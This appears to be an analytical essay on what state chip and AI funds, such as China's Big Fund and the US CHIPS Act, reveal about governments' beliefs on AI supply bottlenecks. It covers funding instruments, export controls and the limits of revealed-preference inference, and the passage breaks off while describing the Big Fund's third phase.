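# What state investment funds reveal about governments' beliefs on AI bottlenecks

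## What do state chip and AI funds pay for?

State chip and AI funds give grants, loans or guarantees, or buy shares, to build up a country's chip or AI industry. They include both sovereign wealth funds and subsidy programmes. China set up the best-known chip fund in 2014, and the United States passed its CHIPS Act in 2022. The European Union, Japan and the Gulf states have also put large sums into factories, data centres, power supply and AI companies.

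Each of these governments decides what to buy first based partly on what it thinks its bottleneck is. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits how much AI a country can build or use, so adding more of any other input helps little. For example, a country with cheap electricity but no processors would gain little AI capacity from another power station. Analysts therefore look at a fund's spending mix, the share of its money that goes to each input, for clues to what the government believes.

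### From a design file to a trained model

State chip and AI funds pay for eight kinds of things, all of them involved in designing and making an AI accelerator (a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks very fast) and using it to produce a finished model.

Engineers at Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon design a chip by laying out billions of transistors with software, most of it from two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys. MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy, counts that software among the industry's chokepoints. The designer sends the finished file to a fab, or chip factory, where machines print the pattern onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. MacroPolo estimates that each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to make. A fab also needs etching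 and deposition machines, largely from American and Japanese firms, and many chemicals, gases and photomasks. These inputs make up one category, *tools, materials and design software*.

The factory itself falls under *leading-edge logic fabs*. Logic chips perform computations, unlike memory chips, which store data. "Leading-edge" refers to the newest manufacturing processes, labelled 5 nanometres, 3 nanometres and so on, though the labels no longer measure anything on the chip. Taiwan's TSMC has the vast majority of global capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, according to *AI Chip Components*, a data set from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, has produced chips at 7 nanometres, a process that TSMC pioneered in 2018. *Semiconductors*, an overview from the German China think tank MERICS, puts the lag at roughly five years.

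The accelerator's circuit board also carries simpler parts, such as the chips that regulate its voltage. These chips come from *mature-chip fabs*, which use older processes. China has many of them. Car and arms makers also depend on mature chips, so a government may well fund these fabs for reasons that have little to do with AI.

*Memory* also limits accelerators, which spend much of their time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor, shortens the wait. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 HBM made up about two thirds of what the four big American designers spent on chip components.

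The processor and memory must also be joined into one unit. Ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough, so TSMC places the pieces side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a technique it calls CoWoS. TSMC controls essentially all the capacity for it. The major companies in conventional assembly and testing are ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China. Data must also travel between accelerators, and putting optical parts right beside the processors cuts the energy and delay (Cytera, 2026, *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*). Joining processors to memory and linking accelerators make up the category *packaging and optical links*.

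*Data centres and electricity* covers the buildings that house thousands of finished accelerators, with their network switches, cooling and large power connections. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud business worldwide. Nobody dominates electricity in that way, and it is the one input on this route that a country mostly has to produce at home. Researchers then use the accelerators to train a model for weeks or months. American labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba behind them. *Models, AI firms, research and talent* covers funding for model development, AI companies, and university research and training.

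The last of the eight is *safety, evaluation and security*, which covers finding out what a model can do and how it fails, and protecting chips, buildings and model files from theft, tampering and attack. It is the only one that a builder can largely skip and still get a working model.

Shortage and dependence are different problems. An input is short when the world makes too little of it. A country is dependent when a foreign state or firm can cut off its supply, even if the input is plentiful for everyone else. More money can secure a place in the queue for HBM, which is in short supply. It cannot get China an EUV machine, because ASML makes them and China is not allowed to buy them.

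### The instruments

A grant is the simplest way to pay. Under the CHIPS Act, the US Commerce Department agrees on milestones with a company (a finished building, installed machines, a minimum output) and pays once the company proves it has met them. The department may also demand its money back if the whole project misses a final date, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog office. The state therefore owes a fixed sum on known conditions. Outsiders can usually find out the amount and the recipient, but not whether the company would have built the factory anyway.

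A loan costs the state less than its face value because most borrowers repay, so loans and direct funding should not be added together as if they were equivalent. In 2026, for example, the Commerce Department lent USA Rare Earth, a metals and magnet company, $1.3 billion alongside $277 million of direct funding. The subsidy in a loan is the gap between its interest rate and the rate a bank would have charged, which outsiders seldom know. This subsidy can be large. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain 2026) cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that cheap borrowing was worth more than 2 percent of revenue to Chinese firms in 2023. It was the largest form of support the OECD measured for those firms, but no fund counts it in its headline total.

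When a state guarantees a loan, it pays nothing at first but promises to cover some or all of the lender's losses if the borrower fails. If a bank lends a chipmaker $1 billion under an 80 percent guarantee, the treasury may pay nothing or as much as $800 million, and nobody will know which for years. Congress let the Commerce Department use up to $6 billion of its CHIPS Act money for loans and guarantees, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

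Governments also fund chip factories through tax credits, which are easy to overlook. A company that builds a chip factory in the United States can take 35 percent of its eligible capital spending off its tax bill (25 percent until a 2025 law raised the rate) if construction begins before December 31, 2026. Officials don't choose which companies receive the credit, and the total depends on how much companies build. Cytera notes that TSMC plans to spend $165 billion in the country. If two thirds of that earned the full credit, the Treasury would give up about $38.5 billion, nearly as much as Congress set aside for all manufacturing grants and loans under the programme. This figure is only an illustration, and outsiders can't calculate the real one because tax returns are confidential.

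A government that takes an equity stake shares in the company's losses as well as its profits. In August 2025 the US government negotiated a 9.9 percent stake in Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from awards Intel had already won, and officials dropped the remaining milestones for Intel's factories as part of the deal. Adding the awards to the share purchase would count the same money twice.

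A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's savings, often from oil and usually worldwide. The most important example for AI is MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi. Such a fund commits the state to fairly little because it can sell its shares. It also invests for a return, so a purchase may reflect a view about prices rather than a national shortage. Gulf funds disclose only some of their holdings.

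China's government guidance funds are the least transparent of these funds. *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes the usual pattern: a ministry or city sets a fundraising target, contributes 20 to 30 percent itself, and seeks the rest from "social capital," which often means state banks and state-owned enterprises rather than private investors. Professional managers then buy shares in companies, or in other funds that do so. In the first phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), the finance ministry held about 26 percent, the investment arm of a state development bank 23 percent and the state tobacco company 14 percent. A Chinese commentator quoted in the paper found no private money in it. DiPippo and colleagues report that more than half of local funds had contracts obliging a start-up to buy back its equity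 if it missed a revenue or listing target, which makes the investment similar to a loan.

### Announced, committed and paid

Announced money is a sum somebody has named in public, committed money is a sum the state has signed a contract to pay, and paid money has left the treasury.

The American chip manufacturing programme has paid out much less than Congress provided. Congress provided $39 billion in 2022. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had signed awards for $31.2 billion in direct funding and paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent, of that amount, according to GAO. In July 2026 the department also announced letters of intent, which are not contracts, worth $874 million for seven companies. Twelve companies that had signed preliminary terms for factory grants still had no final award on the public record in June 2026.

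Governments can also cancel their commitments. GAO found that the department had cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress gave it for chip research. Announcements can have effects long before any payment. The Congressional Research Service cites economists who found that American chip companies were hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law.

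Chinese totals need even more care. DiPippo and colleagues put commitments to guidance funds at over ¥13 trillion by 2025, with roughly half invested. "Commitments" here means capital that investors have pledged, but local governments often pledged money they could not deliver, so part of the ¥13 trillion is closer to announced than to committed. Even good sources sometimes count money raised as money invested. MERICS writes that China has invested more than ¥686 billion through the Big Fund since 2014, but that is the sum of what the fund's three phases raised. The third phase dates only from 2024, so a good part of that money has probably not been invested yet.

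State funds of similar size can also spend their money over very different periods. Lim (2024), in *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*, puts the third phase of China's Big Fund, at ¥344 billion ($47.5 billion), roughly level with the CHIPS Act. The totals are similar, but the Chinese fund has a 15-year term, according to All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*, while Congress spread its $39 billion for manufacturing over five fiscal years. Spread evenly, that is about $3.2 billion a year for the Chinese fund and $7.8 billion for the American programme. These averages are crude because neither will spend evenly (the last American projects should finish in 2033), but they show why it is misleading to compare a multi-year total with one year's budget. A fund that holds shares can also sell them and reinvest the proceeds, which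 a grant programme cannot do.

### What US export controls restrict

A government's purchases depend on what others will sell it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the technology to make them since October 2022. The rules also cover many foreign products that rely on American technology. According to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), they apply to powerful AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the tools for advanced chipmaking and packaging, including extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines and some older deep-ultraviolet ones. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of this equipment, have partly aligned their rules with the American ones. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 is meant to tighten the limits on tools and bring the two allies' rules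 closer to those of the US, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

China can buy some chips with US permission. Since January, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have judged applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and the volume sold to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

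Chinese firms could also rent computing power abroad. A November 2026 rule restricts this by requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing speed. That is around 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling, a small data centre by current standards.

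US export rules have loosened for at least one Gulf country, the UAE. Since July 2026, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The exemption for agencies does not cover government-owned corporations, and for MGX the US has said only that it intends to review applications favourably. Exports of such chips to Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need a licence.

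Export controls can change within weeks, and a fund with a 15-year term has to plan around that. In 2025, BIS told design-software firms that they needed licences for Chinese sales, then withdrew the requirement that July once China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), another law firm's review, describes Washington as increasingly using the controls as a tool of foreign policy.

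### The main vehicles

In the table, the Chinese amounts come from Lim and the American ones from GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The European totals include private money that officials hope to attract. MGX's figure is a reported target, and the figure for Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund is its total assets, most of which are unrelated to AI.

| Place | Vehicle | Year | Headline size | Instrument |
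|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Big Fund, phase I | 2014 | ¥138.7 billion ($19.5 billion) | Guidance fund |
| China | Big Fund, phase II | 2019 | ¥204.1 billion ($28.7 billion) | Guidance fund |
| China | Big Fund, phase III | 2024 | ¥344 billion ($47.5 billion), 15-year term | Guidance fund |
| United States | CHIPS Act manufacturing incentives | 2022 | $39 billion | Grants, loans and guarantees, some in return for equity since 2025 |
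| United States | CHIPS Act research programmes | 2022 | $11 billion | Research awards |
| United States | Investment tax credit for chip factories | 2022 | No fixed total; 35 percent of eligible spending | Tax credit |
| European Union | European Chips Act | 2023 | €43 billion by 2030, public and private | Mainly grants from member states |
| European Union | InvestAI | 2025 | €200 billion target, public and private | Co-investment with companies |
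| Japan | AI and semiconductor support framework | 2024 | More than ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2030 | Grants, equity and guarantees |
| Gulf (UAE) | MGX | 2024 | Up to $100 billion in assets | State-backed investment company |
| Gulf (Saudi Arabia) | Public Investment Fund | 1971 | Over $900 billion in total assets | Sovereign wealth fund |

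## How far can spending show what a government believes?

A fund's total size can't show what a government thinks is holding back its AI, partly because big economies spend more on everything. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) estimate that China's support for chips between 2010 and 2022 was well above any other country's, but their rough figures show South Korea spending more per $1,000 of GDP ($51 against China's $42). How a government divides its spending looks more useful. The usual argument is that a government wants more AI capacity and spends where each unit of money does most to relax the tightest limit, so its spending mix shows which limit it thinks is tightest.

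Governments' desire for AI capacity explains only some of their spending. Goldberg and colleagues found 58 policies supporting chipmaking in 17 countries and classified the goals officials gave for them. Officials cited growth and development for 38 policies, international competitiveness for 23, resilience for 10 and national security for 6, sometimes giving several goals for one policy. AI was not a separate category. A government that built fabs in 2015 to create an export industry may now find them useful for AI, but the decision to build them is not evidence of what it thought AI needed.

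Governments can also relax a limit without spending much money. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define industrial policy as any deliberate attempt to change what an economy produces, and their examples include training, exemptions from regulations and roundtables between officials and companies. They point out that if two industries each hold back because the other hasn't invested, a government could in principle bring the companies together and ask them to commit at the same time. A government that thinks electricity is its tightest limit might speed up permits for power lines and spend almost nothing. Money can't relax some limits at all, such as China's lack of EUV machines. At best, then, a spending mix shows the tightest limit that a government thinks its money can relax.

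### Revealed preference

Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference. The American economist Paul Samuelson started it in 1938. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he wanted to rid economics of utility, which nobody could measure, and work from observable choices instead. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she has revealed that she prefers tea. To be consistent, she must not buy coffee on another day when she could have afforded the tea. Later economists showed how to turn a finite list of consistent choices into a ranking of all the options and use it to predict purchases they had not seen.

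The method works for shoppers because the observer knows what a shopper turned down and can assume that she alone does the choosing, knows what she is buying, and has the same tastes from one day to the next.

A state chip fund meets few of these conditions. Funds seldom publish the proposals they rejected. In China, no single body makes the choices, because Beijing issues guidelines and the provinces design and fund their own programmes. Goldberg and colleagues found that around two thirds or more of the 31 provinces were carrying out the chip policy in each of the last three Five-Year Plans in their study. China's spending mix therefore combines the choices of dozens of governments, some of which may care mainly about their own tax base.

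Philosophers who criticize revealed preference have mostly attacked its assumption that the chooser knows what she is buying. Beck borrows the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would wrongly predict what she eats next. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, even said that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

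To infer a government's beliefs from its state fund's spending, an analyst has to assume what the government wants. If the analyst knew that it cared only about AI capacity, they could infer from its purchases what it believes is scarce. But the same factory could serve AI or jobs in a declining steel region, so an analyst who can't tell which of these the government cares about can't infer its beliefs from the purchase.

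Some economists and philosophers would say that a preference is just a pattern in choices, with no hidden state of mind for an observer to get wrong. McFadden (1976) took a similar approach to a public agency in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, which studied how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes. McFadden looked for a rule that the agency behaved *as if* it were following, including how much weight it gave political factors. Such a rule may be enough to predict the next freeway route, but it is less useful for chip funds. A highway agency chooses repeatedly between routes that an outsider can compare, whereas a chip fund makes a modest number of very different awards. The reason for an award also matters once circumstances change. A government that subsidises packaging because it is scarce should stop when the scarcity ends, while one that does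 it for the jobs will carry on.

### Displacement

Suppose a government does care about nothing except AI capacity, and that everyone knows it. Its spending mix can still mislead because of displacement, the part of public money that replaces private money companies would have spent anyway. Here is a simple model of the problem, purely as an illustration and with invented numbers. If every category costs the same per unit, then

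appeal of a category = gain from relaxing it × (1 − displacement)

where the gain is the extra AI capacity the government expects from one more unit.

Suppose the government believes that electricity is the tightest limit and gives it a gain of 10. It also expects that utilities and cloud companies would have paid for nine tenths of the new supply without state money, so displacement is 0.9 and the appeal is 10 × 0.1 = 1. Packaging has a gain of only 4, but private investors would have covered just half of it, so its appeal is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The government is therefore right to fund packaging even though it believes that electricity is the tighter limit.

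An analyst who knew both displacement figures could conclude from that choice that the government doesn't think electricity is more than five times as tight as packaging, because packaging beats electricity in this example as long as electricity's gain is below 20. That bound is very loose, and the outcome also depends heavily on what companies would have done without the subsidy, which nobody can observe. The two categories would have tied if officials had put displacement in electricity at 0.8, and at 0.7 electricity would have scored 3 and won the money.

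The simple reading of a spending mix therefore works best when public money displaces private investment to a similar degree in every category. It works worst where private investors are already spending heavily, as American technology companies are on data centres. If the United States devoted a low share of public spending to data centres, officials could see no shortage of them, or they could see a severe one and expect companies to deal with it.

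The assumption that every category costs the same is also generous. The model puts all the money into the category with the highest score. Real funds split their money, which makes sense if each extra dollar in a category achieves less than the one before. A government would then shift money until the last dollar did equally well everywhere, and the shares would depend largely on how much money each category can use. If fixing a shortage of fabs took $20 billion and fixing a shortage of people who can test AI models took $200 million, a government that thought both equally urgent would give testing about 1 percent of the total. In the cheaper categories, above all safety and evaluation, a small share is therefore weak evidence of a lack of concern. Comparing the money with what the work would cost is more informative than comparing it with the price of a fab.

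Loans make the shares even harder to interpret. Goldberg and colleagues count a loan or an equity purchase at its full value because they want to know where governments direct their money, and money lent to a chipmaker can't be used elsewhere. The OECD instead tries to count only the subsidy in a loan, because it wants to know how far governments have distorted the market. The full value seems the better starting point for inferring beliefs, but it overstates the priority of any category that governments support mainly with loans at close to market rates, since a bank might have made many of those loans.

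### Other reasons for the same purchase

Governments do, of course, want things besides AI capacity. Juhász and colleagues have a small model of this. A government picks a subsidy *s* to make λg + π(s) as large as possible, where g is economic performance, π(s) is the purely political benefit of paying the subsidy (to well-connected firms, for instance) and λ is the weight the government puts on the economy. The subsidy improves performance by offsetting a market failure of size θ, in an economy whose productivity is A. It also has a cost, φα(s), which rises faster and faster as the subsidy grows, and φ is larger for less capable governments. Rearranging the condition for the best choice gives

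θA = φα′(s) − π′(s)/λ

The left side is what the last bit of subsidy adds to the economy. On the right, α′ is the extra cost of that last bit and π′ is its extra political benefit.

An outsider sees only the subsidy, *s*, and, eventually, how the industry performs. A large subsidy is equally consistent with a severe market failure and no political motive, or with no market failure (θ = 0) and a large enough political benefit. Juhász and colleagues use the model to challenge older research, which found that subsidised industries did worse than others and took this as proof of bad policy. They show that a government serving special interests and a government serving the public would both produce that pattern, so the two are "observationally equivalent". If θ is replaced by the government's own estimate of a shortage, the same problem arises for anyone trying to infer its beliefs.

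The amount and category of spending are not enough to tell a government's motives apart, but contract terms can help identify a *jobs and regions* motive. Juhász and colleagues treat decent jobs as a legitimate public benefit because they ease social problems that no employer pays for. A government that wanted such jobs would favour fabs over design software, because a fab employs many people in one place. It would also tie the money to hiring and push the plant towards a region that needs work, even one short of suppliers and engineers. A government that wanted chips would tie the money to output. The construction and output milestones in CHIPS Act awards look more like the terms of a government that wants chips, although officials can want jobs without writing them into a milestone.

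A *defence* motive shows in the kind and number of chips a government funds. Armed forces need modest numbers of many different chips, often for decades and from a supplier they trust. A defence ministry might therefore pay a high price for a small domestic fab using older processes, which would do little for anyone training large models. Goldberg and colleagues find national security as a stated goal in Europe, the United States, Japan and Canada from 2018 onwards. This way of identifying a defence motive fails if the armed forces themselves want large amounts of AI computing.

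*Lobbying* should affect which firms get money even among those that make similar products. Lin and Zhu built a data set for this kind of comparison by matching American federal subsidies from 2010 to 2021 to company records, with more than 2 million yearly observations of firms. They compare two explanations, that the government backs critical industries to counter foreign rivals and that politicians use subsidies to win votes and reward allies. If two companies make equally critical parts and the one in the closely fought district gets the grant, scarcity can't explain the choice between them.

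A government may also build on *existing strengths*, which can make economic sense because chipmakers' unit costs fall with practice. Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of around 22 percent, which by the usual definition means that unit costs fall by that much each time total past output doubles. They also find that experience with one manufacturing process carries over to others in the same foundry, so a subsidy for an older process might be a step towards the leading edge. Governments can also fund the same category for different reasons. In their data, the governments that support assembly, packaging and testing are typically those of emerging economies (Brazil in 2011, Russia and Thailand in 2021), which probably see it as the easiest way into the industry. Japan, the United States and Canada have also begun to pay for it, though they probably do not need a way in.

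Spending outside a country's strengths is better evidence of what its government believes. India had no established chip industry but ranks fourth in the data by amount. Protecting incumbents therefore can't explain much of its spending, but ambition, jobs or prestige still could.

Governments also copy rivals. Global Trade Alert, a group that tracks trade and subsidy measures, measured how often one large economy follows another's subsidy or import restriction with a subsidy for the same low-carbon technology. The EU responded to Chinese and American moves within two years almost every time, and the United States did so at least 60 percent of the time. These figures cover only clean energy, and some of the matches may be chance. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 52,000 industrial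 policy measures in 75 countries since 2009, or roughly 40 a year for the average country. With so many measures and a window as long as two years, some would match a rival's by chance.

Chips and other advanced technology show a similar convergence. Martín Espejo (2026) reports that China, the EU and the United States now direct most of their industrial subsidies to the same narrow group of advanced and dual-use sectors (those with both civilian and military uses). China made this shift over more than a decade, while the EU turned sharply after 2017 and the United States after 2020. This order fits imitation, but it also fits three governments independently noticing the same problem. A better sign of copying would be a government that funds the same categories as its rival despite being in a completely different position, for example by subsidising memory as China does when its own companies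 can buy all the memory they need.

Supply-chain economics provides one more motive, unrelated to AI. In *Industrial Policies in Production Networks*, Liu (2019) asked which sectors a well-meaning government with little money should subsidise first when firms face frictions such as costly credit. The answer tends to be upstream sectors, which supply many other sectors and buy little from them. Liu's slides for the paper use a chain in which iron goes into machines and machines go into textiles. Suppose, for example, that borrowing adds 25 percent to the price of every input and that each firm spends a fixed share of its revenue on inputs, including interest. For every dollar the textile firm spends on machines, the machine maker gets 80 cents and the lender gets 20. The machine maker then has less to spend on iron, and a fifth of that spending also goes to interest, so the iron maker gets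 64 cents for every dollar it would have received without these borrowing costs. Iron shrinks the most, although the iron maker's own credit is no worse than the other firms'.

Liu's measure of this effect, *distortion centrality*, divides what the economy would gain from giving a sector slightly more resources by the sector's current size. It averages 1 across sectors, so a government that subsidised all of them evenly would gain nothing. The heavy and chemical industries that South Korea promoted in the 1970s scored well above the rest. In modern China, private firms in high-scoring sectors borrow more easily and pay lower interest and less tax. Liu estimates that these policies, together with support for state-owned firms, made the Chinese economy 6.7 percent more efficient.

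Chipmaking tools and materials are upstream too, so a subsidy for them fits both Liu's logic and a belief that tools are the bottleneck for AI. A government that followed Liu's logic would also support steel and basic chemicals, while one that worried about AI would single out the few tools and materials that accelerators need. Liu says the study doesn't explain how governments reached their decisions, though it cites official documents from Taiwan, South Korea and China that name links between industries as a criterion. Theory also doesn't provide a single sensible mix of spending to compare with a real one. Markus' Academy's *Industrial Policy* (2024), which summarizes a later talk by Liu, covers four papers on different mechanisms in supply networks, with varying policy recommendations.

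### Shortage or dependence

Even a government that thinks only about AI might be buying either more of an input or a safer source of it. Bown and Wang (2024) name two recent worries behind chip policy, the rise of China's chip industry and the concentration of production in a few other places in East Asia, and neither is about a shortage. Even if TSMC made more than enough chips for everybody, a government in Washington or Tokyo would still worry about a war or blockade around Taiwan.

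The earlier model can handle this if it uses the expected gain. Suppose an input is plentiful today, so one more unit brings no gain. If the government sees a 20 percent chance that a foreign state will cut off the supply, and a domestic source would then be worth 30, the expected gain is 6. Displacement is probably low because, as Juhász and colleagues note, companies don't take full account of how their choice of suppliers affects national security. With displacement at 0.2, the appeal is 4.8, more than twice that of packaging. The government therefore reasonably puts most of its money into an input that nobody is short of, and its spending shows a belief about how other governments will behave.

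Some observations can distinguish a government's worry about shortage from a worry about dependence. Shortages show up in prices, waiting times and sold-out order books, while dependence shows up in where suppliers are located and in export rules. A government worried about shortage should welcome new capacity anywhere it can buy from, including in an allied country. A government worried about dependence will pay extra for a plant at home, and may prefer a domestic owner even if a foreign one is more efficient. When a glut lowers prices, the case for relieving a shortage weakens, but the case for independence remains and may grow stronger if cheap imports are driving domestic producers out of business.

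Goldberg and colleagues found that resilience to supply disruptions was already a stated aim of the Chinese and Indian governments in the early 2010s. The American export controls of 2022 may have made Beijing see disruption as more likely, but its interest in self-sufficiency is older. Goldberg and colleagues also found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, so spending can reduce dependence less than a fund's ambitions suggest. A government can therefore spend heavily on tools while realistically expecting to rely on other countries for a long time.

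### Which evidence counts for more

The best evidence is probably a change in priorities within one fund. Comparing China's mix with Japan's also means comparing different industries, politics and private investors. Comparing one fund with itself a few years later holds much of that constant. If the same ministries and shareholders moved money from fabs to tools, a constant preference for factory jobs can't explain the shift. The Big Fund is the obvious candidate because its priorities changed between phases. Even there, displacement can change as private investors arrive or leave, and new leaders may have different allies to reward. The evidence is stronger if the change closely follows an event that made one input harder to get and nothing else about the fund changed at the time.

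Money a government has paid out is better evidence of its beliefs than money it has announced. Governments can announce measures quickly and with little effort. Jakubik and colleagues count at least 305 that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East within its first two months. Headline figures can also hide how much goes to a particular sector. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a 2021 Japanese recovery package worth $489 billion, of which about $6 billion was for semiconductors. The amounts they record for tax credits are what governments intended to spend, and the eventual cost depends on how many companies claim the credits. They have a good reason to prefer intentions, since they want to capture what a state was trying to do whether or not it succeeded, and the same reason applies to studying beliefs. But an intention that survived a contract, a budget round and a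 change of government is stronger evidence than one that was only announced.

Payments are also a biased measure, because they arrive late and go first to the projects that are quickest to finish. The distribution of US payments on factory awards so far, for example, partly reflects which companies reached their milestones soonest. Early in a programme, signed contracts that have not been cancelled are probably a better guide to a government's beliefs.

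Stated reasons help only when they are specific. *The return of industrial policy in data* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) finds that strategic competitiveness was the dominant motive that governments gave for their measures in 2023. An official could give that reason for nearly any purchase, so it doesn't distinguish one bottleneck from another. If a ministry instead says it is funding packaging because finished processors are held up for lack of it, that statement could turn out to be false. The reason and the spending support each other if the money goes to the dense kind of packaging that accelerators need, but not if it goes to ordinary assembly lines in the minister's home province.

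A choice is better evidence of what a government believes when it loses the government political support. Juhász and colleagues argue that the real test of industrial policy is whether a government can let losers go. They contrast two American loan guarantees, one to Tesla, which helped the carmaker survive, and one to Solyndra, a solar company that the government backed long after its failure was clear. Dropping a failing national champion loses a government support, and so does giving a foreign company money that a domestic rival wanted. The equation from their model shows why these choices are better evidence. If paying a bit more would reduce the government's political support, then π′(s) is negative and the last term adds to the right side. The economic gain θA must then be larger than the extra cost φα′(s), whatever weight λ the government gives to politics. An analyst still wouldn't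 know how large a gain the government expected, or whether it was thinking of AI, but could rule out that it paid only to please its supporters.

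## What has China paid for, and why did its priorities change?

China's Big Fund has raised money three times since 2014, so analysts can compare its three phases. The sums that Chinese companies have disclosed only partly fit the usual account of how the fund's priorities changed, and the two largest don't fit it at all. In that account, Phase I built factories, Phase II filled gaps in the supply chain, and Phase III has turned to the tools, materials and packaging that foreign governments can cut off.

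### Phase I: factories

The first phase of China's Big Fund raised ¥138.7 billion in 2014. Beijing wanted to replace imported chips of every kind, and AI was barely a consideration. According to *China's Big Fund*, a news page from the Taiwanese technology daily DIGITIMES, the targets were 40 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

According to industry data in *China's "Big Fund III" Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, 60 to 70 percent of Phase I's capital went to chip manufacturing and about 1 percent each to equipment and materials. Of the amount raised, that is ¥83 billion to ¥97 billion for manufacturing and about ¥1.4 billion each for equipment and materials.

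The split made sense in 2014, though it looks lopsided now. Chinese factories could still buy most of the foreign machines they wanted, so China needed factories more than toolmakers. A new factory also costs billions of dollars, and China's toolmakers were probably too small to use that much money. The 1 percent share for toolmakers is therefore weak evidence that officials thought tools were unimportant.

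TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) counts 75 Phase I projects at 23 companies. The fund backed the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong (which make chips that other companies design), the memory maker YMTC, and the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu. It also bought stakes in NAURA, which makes chipmaking machines, and Empyrean, which makes design software. As early as 2014, it chose Piotech, a maker of deposition machines, for support. The fund was therefore investing in tools from the start, but with very little money.

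### Phase II: more factories, and memory

Phase II raised ¥204.1 billion in 2019, as the United States was tightening restrictions on Chinese technology companies. Sources differ on what it bought. In *China's Big Fund 3.0*, Lee emphasises specialised parts of the supply chain, such as etching machines and testing equipment. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese financial site Anue, says the fund paid more attention to the supply chain but still put chip factories first. Both accounts can be true if the fund made more deals with toolmakers but put more money into factories. Its largest single investment was $1.5 billion (about ¥10.7 billion) in SMIC, or 5 percent of the money it raised.

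Phase II also bought about 8.7 percent of CXMT and 11.4 percent of YMTC, in which Phase I already held 12 percent. CXMT makes DRAM, the memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off and matters much less to an accelerator. Both companies date from 2016, when Beijing began to push for self-sufficiency in memory, six years before Washington restricted AI chips. The two stakes probably reflect that earlier goal, so they are poor evidence of any belief about AI.

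### Phase III: three tracks

The government registered Phase III on May 24, 2024, with ¥344 billion from 19 shareholders. According to TechNode (2024), the finance ministry holds 17.4 percent (about ¥60 billion) and the investment arm of China Development Bank holds 10.5 percent (about ¥36 billion). The six largest state-owned commercial banks together pledged ¥114 billion, a third of the fund. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, four of them pledged ¥21.5 billion each, Bank of Communications ¥20 billion and Postal Savings Bank ¥8 billion. Banks have to repay depositors, which may be one reason the fund has moved slowly.

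TrendForce's 2026 report, which draws on the Chinese chip-news site ijiwei, describes three tracks. The busiest covers equipment and materials and is run by a sub-fund, Guotou Jixin, which opened in December 2024 with ¥71 billion, 99.9 percent of it from Phase III. In September 2025 the sub-fund committed up to ¥450 million to Piotech Jianke, a Piotech subsidiary that makes machines for stacking chips and bonding them directly to one another, a step that future generations of HBM are likely to need. This was the first deal Phase III made public, 16 months after Phase III was registered. Piotech Jianke was a very young business, with revenue of ¥1.1 million and a loss of ¥37 million in the first half of 2025.

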